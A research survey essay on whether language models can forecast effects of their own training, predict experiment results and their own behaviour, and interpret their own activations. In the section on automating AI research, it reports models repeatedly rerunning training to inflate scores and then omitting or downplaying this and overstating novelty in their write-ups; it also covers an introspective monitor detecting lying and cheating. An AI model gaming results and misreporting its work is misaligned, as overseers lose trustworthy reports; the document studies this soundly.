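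A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights beat all three baselines on every group of test pairs. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had larger errors than both shuffled baselines. Much of its error came from forecasting the wrong overall level of harmfulness, but its forecasts also correlated less well with the results than the baseline that used the question domain. That baseline was almost perfect for this small model, so the choice of training data hardly affected its behaviour and there was little to forecast. The two models also came from different generations of Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show that forecasting requires a certain size.

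People could probably have made these forecasts too. Anyone who has seen a few cases can easily guess that harmful advice in one area leads to harmful advice in another. The researchers therefore built a second set of domains from preferences and habits, such as how someone apologizes or how many books they read in a year. Fine-tuning on one of these domains sometimes affected another. For instance, a model that learned to name "artist" as its dream job was also more likely to handle stress with creative activities. Meta-training worked well on these domains for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, but a person could guess many of these links too.

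In one example with a 4-billion-weight model, the training answers used old German names, such as Danzig, for cities now in Poland. After fine-tuning, the model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the aggressor, presumably because the names suggested the Second World War. The original model, given the examples only in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia. The meta-trained model forecast Belgium and Montenegro, which differed from the original model's answer but still didn't match the fine-tuned model's.

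Qiu and colleagues also looked for cases that people could not foresee. They tried nine examples of strange generalization from earlier research, along with datasets based on historical figures, broad personas and reversed facts. None of these produced truly surprising behaviour in models of up to 14 billion weights, so they could not test the forecaster on such cases. They say that forecasting what humans can't foresee remains an open question. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) may help supply the missing cases. One of its prompts shows a language model only a dataset and asks it to list specific changes that fine-tuning would cause, in order of likelihood.

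The project shows that a model can learn to forecast some effects of its own fine-tuning, but not that being the model that was fine-tuned helped it do so. The researchers expected that an existing ability to introspect would make meta-training efficient, but they didn't train a different model to make the same forecasts. With 2,500 domain pairs to learn from, another model might have learned the same regularities.

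Some evidence suggests that models share these regularities. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models showed a behaviour in the domain they were trained on and in another domain. After a transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, the results for each pair of domains fell close to a straight line. When training updated the whole model, the slope for a given pair was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. A researcher could therefore fit the line on some models and use it to forecast the results for others. The more of this behaviour models have in common, the less self-knowledge could help a model predict the effects of its own training.

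Forecasting without any training is less precise so far. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting unintended behaviour from the fine-tuning data and the untuned model. It predicted that a Qwen model would show one such behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method still gave a warning, whereas searching the data for suspicious keywords or meanings did not. For another Qwen model, the forecast took 449 seconds on one GPU, while fine-tuning took 2,519.

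### Which research idea will work?

An AI researcher who could predict the results of experiments would save a great deal of computing time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can make such predictions. They gave models pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the training data cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

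Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even when it could consult earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, it was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than random. That may be slightly harsh, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing randomly each time would score only 25% under this rule.

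Wen and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. The system got 64.4% right and majority votes of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 60%. On unpublished ideas, which the system could not have read about, it got 63.6%. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. Both models were transformers trained by gradient descent, so their resemblance to the systems they were making predictions about can't explain the difference.

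Newer models can make useful forecasts without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions. They then asked five models to predict the new score from the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes and explaining about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76% and Kimi K3 for 69%. All five underestimated large effects. Half of the proposals were meant to make the score worse, and some of those may have been easier to judge than a choice between two serious ideas.

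Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of others. They did not test whether the models judged their own ideas more accurately.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, included the statistical baselines that such tests often lack. They collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours of GPU time, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of each change in a test set. Two simple methods learned from records of earlier experiments: averaging the results of the most similar changes (nearest neighbours) and ridge regression. The rank correlations between predicted and actual results were as follows:

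| Subject of the experiments | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Training on another model's math answers | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
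| Running a finished model faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Without records, Opus 5 mostly did worse than the simple methods, but it beat them everywhere when its prompt included the same records. Seeing records of particular experiments also helped more than extra reasoning. On the small language model, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

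The last row of the table covers changes that make a finished model run faster. These involve no training, so the row comes closest to comparing gradient descent with something else. Without records, Opus 5 ranked these changes about as well as it ranked changes to training, where it averaged 0.50. This is far from a controlled test, because the subjects differ in difficulty and in how much people have written about them, but there is no sign that Opus 5 is especially good at predicting training.

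Opus 5 did have an advantage when the records came from different models and training set-ups. Its correlation averaged 0.73 with these records and 0.63 without any, compared with 0.36 for nearest neighbours and 0.25 for ridge regression. In one case, the change was a variant of Muon, an optimizer the target set-up already used. Nearest neighbours predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Without records, Opus 5 predicted that performance would get worse by 0.035, and it got worse by 0.036. A general understanding of how training methods interact would explain this, and a model could get that understanding from reading.

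### From forecasts to research

A model that could accurately forecast training should also be good at inventing training methods, because it could discard bad ideas without running them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this inventive ability by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new way of training an existing model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

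GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably read the original paper still failed to match its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

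In their write-ups, both models overstated what they had done. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score. In their transcripts, they recognized that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the work they were based on. So a model's report of what training achieved can be unreliable even when the model has just watched the training run.

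Models released since then are better at AI research overall, but progress is uneven. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%. On pretraining tasks, which are the closest to the process that made the models, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The low scores on these tasks may partly reflect the scale. Where the best possible score is zero loss, no language model could reach it, because ordinary text is never perfectly predictable.

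## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

The project that trained models to forecast their own fine-tuning didn't check whether a different model could learn to make the same forecasts. Researchers have made this comparison for an easier task, predicting a model's current behaviour. Some found that models predict themselves better than other models do, while others found no such advantage. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in what the models had to predict.

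### The privileged access test

The standard test compares two models, A and B:

1. Record how A behaves on many prompts.
2. Fine-tune A to answer questions about these records.
3. Fine-tune B on the same questions and answers, which are still about A.
4. Ask both models how A would behave on new prompts, and compare their accuracy.

If A had learned only from the records, B should do just as well, or better if it is the more capable model. If A does better, it has privileged access. Researchers often run the test in both directions, because one model may simply be better at this kind of question and would then predict both models more accurately. Privileged access would instead make each model the better predictor of itself.

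If A predicts its own behaviour better than B does, that shows A used information that B didn't get from the records, but it doesn't show that A can observe its own workings. For example, if A is asked whether its answer to a question would be odd or even, it could work out the answer internally and check. B can't use this method because it would work out its own answer instead of A's.

This method, called self-simulation, avoids the main problem with the argument from resemblance, which is that a model can't easily run its own computations on a case described to it. Here, the question contains the prompt itself, so A already does much of the computation needed for the prediction when it processes the text as usual.

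### Short answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Their questions began "Suppose you were asked the following" and gave a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue. The model had to state a property of the answer it would give, for instance its second character. Asking for the whole answer would have been too easy, since a model could ignore the opening words and just respond to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

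Each model trained on 30,000 examples, and the test used kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. Before training, the models did about as well as always giving the most common answer. These are the accuracies afterwards for two of them:

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, by 17 and 13 percentage points, so general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data wouldn't have helped it catch up. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

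The models also learned how likely they were to give different answers, though the training data included only the most likely answer to each question. For example, if Llama would continue a list with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked for the second character of its continuation, it should answer "a" with a probability of 70%. On lists of animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it trained on its own answers. When Llama trained on GPT-4o's answers instead, its average gap in predicting GPT-4o was 21.3 points.

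In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour, whereas one that simulated itself would predict the new behaviour without further training in self-prediction.

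The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a character in their story, or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, because a one-word answer takes about one forward pass, but a review takes hundreds, and a model that must reply immediately can't run them all. Binder and colleagues also had both Llama and GPT-4o predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training on self-prediction also didn't bring consistent gains on other tests of self-knowledge.

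### What would change the answer?

Predicting a second character has little practical use. It would be more useful if a model could say what caused its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using mistakes and oddities from realistic conversations. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model each prompt many times and has Claude Opus look for unexpected behaviour. Claude then edits the prompt to see which changes make the behaviour stop.

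For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When Claude renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on 23,944 questions about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama, producing four predictors. The tests had about 1,400 to 1,500 questions per target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. All four predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversations but had no training on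 the records.

This is strong evidence against a large self-advantage on such questions, because both models had the same data and the test ran in both directions. But Belinda Li and others found a self-advantage with the same pair of models when the question was whether a hint had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a model must learn general patterns in the target's behaviour before it can use any private information. That would take more data when the behaviours are more varied.

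*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports mixed results from using reinforcement learning to train models to estimate how often an edit would change a model's answer. Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself, but a self-advantage did appear between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. General ability seemed to matter at least as much as being the model in question.

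Even frontier models can mispredict their own behaviour in simple cases. When Zeng and colleagues added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

### Behaviour across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models about broader tendencies. One question was how often a model would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user, for each of many school subjects. They compared the predicted rates with the measured ones on nine sets of tests, which also covered lying, bias and cheating. The models had no special training for this in the main experiment. The average correlations with a model's real behaviour were as follows:

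| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

Averaging cancels out some errors, which gives the last row an unfair advantage. But a single model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a correlation of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because on some tests nearly all of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model.

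Records of past behaviour improved predictions, but not because the model recognized itself in them. A model's predictions from its own record had a correlation of 0.19 with its actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record reached 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting themselves.

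Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants, probably from text about them, but little knowledge of their own tendencies. Their plausible explanation is that no single forward pass contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, whereas its response to one prompt forms in a forward pass, where some later step could read it.

### Do a model's explanations reveal more than another model's?

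An explanation can contain useful information even if the model can't answer direct questions about its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, perhaps a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

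(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, though 5% to 15% of them misled all five predictors.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. For GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, a model's own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

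These differences are consistent but small, and the comparison was less strict than the standard test. The substitute explainer hadn't trained on the first model's decisions and saw only one of them. Suppose two doctors make the same diagnosis, one mainly because of the patient's age and the other because of chest pain. Each doctor's reasons would predict that doctor's next diagnosis better than the other doctor's would, even if neither could observe their own thinking. Models that reason before answering could also use their reasoning traces, which the substitutes couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such traces, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

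### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this side effect as a test. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained it to describe these changes. They penalised the model for drifting from the original model's ordinary answers, but some drift remained. Where the two models now behaved differently, the trained model's explanations could match either the original behaviour, which it had been trained to describe, or its own current behaviour.

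The explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments that depended on whether a story was in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original behaviour better.

The effect also persisted when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on Llama's explanations while keeping its behaviour close to the original Qwen's. Llama's correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the hint questions. After this training, Qwen's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted either original model's. However, their overall accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

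Guo and colleagues then looked for a mechanism shared by the model's answers and explanations. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and the explanation. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is inevitable, because an activation that carries information about the question should affect both. The higher correlation suggests that training with the penalty led the model to reuse part of the computation behind its answers when explaining them, as self-simulation would require.

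This is good evidence that a model's explanations can depend on its current workings, not just on its training data. But the main experiment tested which behaviour one model's explanations fit, not whether a second model could have explained that behaviour equally well.

### Looking back over a conversation

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest recent advantage for a model predicting its own behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model has done or will do. The observer uses the same weights, so it has access to the activations that produced the model's responses. The researchers tested whether it could detect behaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating.

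The score is the chance that the observer rates a random case with the behaviour as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907. Two larger models from other developers, trained on the same data about Qwen, averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

This gap probably overstates the value of access to the activations. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 with no such training, just by reading the conversations. The two trained outsiders were therefore poor monitors, for reasons that may have little to do with whose behaviour they were judging. The researchers also tested only one target, so the experiment, unlike a two-way comparison, can't separate self-access from Qwen's general skill at the task.

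### Sampling temperature

A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks a token from the probabilities the network has computed. At a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature it often picks unlikely ones. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence and judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgment as a "lightweight" form of introspection, since the temperature had influenced the report.

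In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could make this judgment by reading the sentence. By the lightweight definition, a person who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever would be introspecting. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

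In one test, two GPT and two Gemini models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. They nearly always reported a high temperature when a prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, and they reported a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

This is a weak test of what information models have about their own workings, because the temperature is applied by software after the network's last layer. The network's only private evidence of the temperature would be that the sentence contained tokens it had given a low probability, and the models apparently didn't use that evidence.

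The requirement about computation also matters for Binder and colleagues' result. An outsider can find the second character of A's answer by giving A the prompt, which takes about as much computation as having A simulate itself. The result therefore satisfies the standard test but may not satisfy Song and colleagues' definition. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports another failure of this kind. In the experiments it covers, a simple linear classifier that reads only a representation of the input does as well as the model.

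### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what the models had to predict and in what the other models had to go on:

| Study | What the model had to state | What the other models had | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | Training on the same records | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama 70B |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether a hint or follow-up would sway it | Training on the same records | None |
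| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | Training on the same records | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit would change its answer | Training on the same task | In some pairs |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Whether it had misbehaved | Training on the same records | Large, in one direction |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why it made a decision | One decision by the model | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
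| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in some way | The same test questions | Almost none |
| Song and colleagues | Its sampling temperature | The same prompt and sentence | None |

This pattern depends more on the task than on anything else. Models do best when one forward pass can produce the answer, or when they have already produced the behaviour and can look back at it. To predict by self-simulation how an edit to a prompt would change its behaviour, a model would have to run itself on both versions and compare the results. In the CHIVE study, it would also have had to imagine many long responses to each version before giving a one-word reply. The hint questions are a problem for this account, because Belinda Li and others found an advantage on them and Binder and colleagues did not.

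Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B showed an advantage in one study and none in another, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Differences in training data could. Binder and colleagues used about as many examples as the CHIVE study, but for a much narrower set of questions.

Changes in behaviour during training might also hide a model's advantage in predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues scored their trained models against the original model's behaviour. If a trained model instead predicted its new behaviour, as in introspective coupling, some correct predictions would count as wrong. But when they kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged during training, its predictions got no better. Changes in behaviour are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their result.

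### Knowing oneself or knowing models in general

If another transformer can predict model A's behaviour as well as A can, A may be relying on general knowledge about language models, which it could have learned from text. The CHIVE study, where Claude could do as well by reading the conversations, is consistent with this, and so are the broad tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar measured.

Similarity is another possible explanation, between general knowledge and access to oneself. According to Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and others argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model predicts itself well because nothing is more similar to it. They found no further benefit from being the same model. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to their access to their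 own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think the results show that models are aware of how they process information.

If similarity helps one model predict another, that supports part of the argument from resemblance. But this similarity includes behaviour and learned representations as well as design. A transformer might predict a recurrent network trained on the same text better than it predicts another transformer trained on different text. Mayne and colleagues took their substitute explanations only from other model families, so they didn't test whether a model from the same family would have done as well as the model itself.

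Even if a model clearly predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, that wouldn't show a special understanding of transformers. A model can simulate itself by running its own weights on a prompt, which requires no knowledge of attention or layers, and a recurrent network could do the same. To test whether design matters, researchers could again use a recurrent network as a control. They could train it and a transformer on the same text, then compare how well each learns to predict other models of both designs.

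## Can a model explain its own activations better than another model can?

Explaining an activation requires information about a model's intermediate steps, whereas a model can predict its own behaviour by self-simulation without that information. Researchers give a language model activations and ask what they represent, or what would happen if they were different. After fine-tuning, models can answer such questions fairly well. They tend to do better on their own activations than on those of an unrelated model, though researchers disagree about why.

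### An activation in place of a word

To ask about an activation, researchers write a prompt such as "What does X mean at layer 12?" and replace the token vector for X with the activation. The model then runs as usual and writes an answer. This can work because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, so the vectors keep the same number of dimensions and much of the same format at every layer.

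Without training, the answers are unreliable. They can depend on how strongly researchers scale the inserted vector, and some sound sensible but have no basis in it, as *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) notes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, therefore fine-tuned models to give better answers. (This is the study, led by Belinda Li, that found a self-advantage on questions about hints.)

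The researchers needed activations with known meanings as training data, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and only a few features are active on any one token. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". An automated method had already written such descriptions for the features of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers inserted a feature into the prompt and took gradient steps that made its existing description a more likely answer.

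### Three kinds of explanation

In the main experiment, five models learned to describe the features of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B: the target itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, the chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B from another developer. For 1,550 features held out of training, a judge model rated how closely each new description matched the existing one.

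The explainers also had to describe whole activations, which they had not seen in training. To score these descriptions, another model used them to predict which tokens in a text would match the activation strongly, and the researchers measured the correlation with the real matches. These are the results, with both scores multiplied by 100. The last column shows how closely the explainer's activations lined up with the target's on the same text:

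| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| The target without fine-tuning, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 | |
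| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | |

The target outperformed Qwen by about 6 points on features and 29 on whole activations. Even without fine-tuning, the target did better than Qwen on whole activations.

The judge's scores probably understate how good the explainer's descriptions were, because some of the existing descriptions were wrong. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its existing description mentioned technical terms, but the fine-tuned Llama correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. A person checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 28 were clear mistakes by the explainer.

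The other two kinds of explanation concern causes. In the second, the explainer predicted the result of a swap test. Suppose the target reads "Paris is the capital of" with a list of possible answers, and researchers copy in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the text, the location of the swap and the inserted activation, and had to state whether the answer would change and to what. In the third, it predicted how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. These tests ran in both directions, and the table gives the share of fully correct predictions:

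| Target | Explainer | Swapped activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Fine-tuning was essential, since without it Qwen got only 5% of the swaps and 9% of the hints right.

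Of the tasks in the self-prediction literature, predicting swaps comes closest to explaining a transformer's computation, because the correct answer depends on which layers and positions carry the information.

### Self-knowledge or shared coordinates?

Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. This could mean that a model has some knowledge of itself that other models lack. A simpler reading is that each model stores information in its own coordinate system, so only the model being explained can use its activations without converting them first.

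Suppose one model represents cities by the vector (1, 0) and fruit by (0, 1), while another does the reverse. If the second model receives the first one's vector for a city, it will describe that vector as fruit. The error comes from the order of the coordinates, not from missing knowledge about cities or the first model's reasoning, so swapping the two coordinates would fix it.

The experiment with Llama-3.1-70B tested something like this. Its vectors have 8,192 entries and the target's have 4,096, so it needed a matrix to convert the target's vectors into its own format. When the matrix started out random and was trained only on the feature descriptions, the model scored 12.6 on whole activations. The score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained the matrix to convert the target's activations on ordinary text into the larger model's activations on the same text. This extra training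 removed 57% of the gap between the larger model's score and the target's on whole activations, and 83% on held-out features, without giving the larger model any extra descriptions.

The remaining gap could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also reflect imperfect alignment, since the similarity was only 21%. The result for Llama-3-8B is more informative because this model is not the target but has almost the same activations. It explained the target as well as the target explained itself. In a second experiment, with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat version of Gemma scored 57.1 on the target's features, while the target scored 43.5. If being the target gave a model a large advantage, these similar models should have done worse than the targets.

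Shared coordinates also explain why the target learned quickly. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score from the judge, compared with 35% for Qwen. Qwen presumably had to learn the conversion from the same examples that taught it to write descriptions.

The paper reports that similar activations predict good explanations, and it treats this similarity as a measure of privileged access. That makes the term rather broad, since Llama-3-8B would then have privileged access to another model's activations.

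The swap and hint results need a further explanation, because the answers depend partly on the text. When the researchers withheld the inserted activation, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own swaps correctly, more than Llama did with the activation. More than half of Qwen's advantage over Llama remained without it. Qwen could have run much of the relevant computation by processing the text, as in self-simulation. The hint questions didn't include an activation. The researchers didn't test a close relative of the target on either task, so it is unclear whether a relative would have matched the target there too.

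### Does the advantage come from the architecture?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel argue that a model's advantage in explaining its own activations follows from the architecture. A model's forward pass always works in its own representational space, while a different model first has to align its space with the target's. On this view, good explanations don't show that the model has a separate process for examining itself, since it can read its own activations much as it reads ordinary text.

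This argument fits the feature results well, but a similar architecture was not enough to explain the target's whole activations. Llama-3.1-70B has basically the same architecture as the target but is larger, and Qwen3-8B has 36 layers instead of 32 and slightly narrower feed-forward networks. Both explained those activations poorly without alignment. The successful explainers shared most of what the target had learned, including which direction represents which concept, and this can differ between two transformers of identical design.

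So the experiment gives little support to the idea that transformers explain transformers well because they share a design. It also didn't include a recurrent network as a control.

Belinda Li and her colleagues caution that fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target, so strictly speaking the model describes an earlier version of itself. They also think that such explanations should always complement direct experiments on a model, and that researchers must check them by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

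### Do the descriptions say more than the input does?

An accurate description of an activation might tell researchers nothing new about the model that produced it. Suppose the target model reads the words "United States", and a second model receives the target's activations and is asked for the country's currency. If the second model answers "dollar", it may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

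Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using questions of this kind from earlier research. They compared a model fine-tuned to read activations with an ordinary copy that received the original text instead. With Llama-3.1-8B, both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. With Ministral, which is similar in size, the fine-tuned model got 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. A model can therefore do well on these tests without being given any activations.

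Another experiment showed that the activations contained enough of the input text to make this explanation plausible. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations at one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This two-step method matched the trained reader on most of the six subjects. On currencies, for instance, it scored 82% and the trained reader scored 79%.

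To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, Millicent Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. The reader identified the country 72% of the time, although it had never trained on these people. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from a target that had learned the shuffled attributes, the reader stated the original, stereotypical attributes more accurately than the shuffled ones. In another version, with made-up names and attributes, it got nothing right.

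In the reverse test, the reader had learned about made-up people and the target hadn't. The reader still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target's activations couldn't have contained the facts, so any correct answers that weren't guesses came from the reader's own knowledge.

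Despite these failures, activations may still contain information beyond the input. Even a simple classifier trained directly on the activations of a target that knew the made-up facts scored only 18% to 38%, so the facts may have been hard to find by any method. The experiments also used fairly small models. But the failures do show that a fluent, correct answer isn't enough evidence that a reader used the target's activations, and that researchers should test readers on cases where the target and the reader would answer differently.

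Belinda Li's explainers received features without any text, so they couldn't have relied on it to answer. However, a feature description mostly states what kind of input activates the feature. The swap questions are more demanding because they concern an activation's effect on the answer, but inserting the activation raised Qwen's accuracy on its own swaps by only about 4 points.

### Representing one's own states

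Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than an accurate report. The report must depend on internal states that can't be recovered from the input, and it must come from a representation of those states. They call the second requirement second-order computation.

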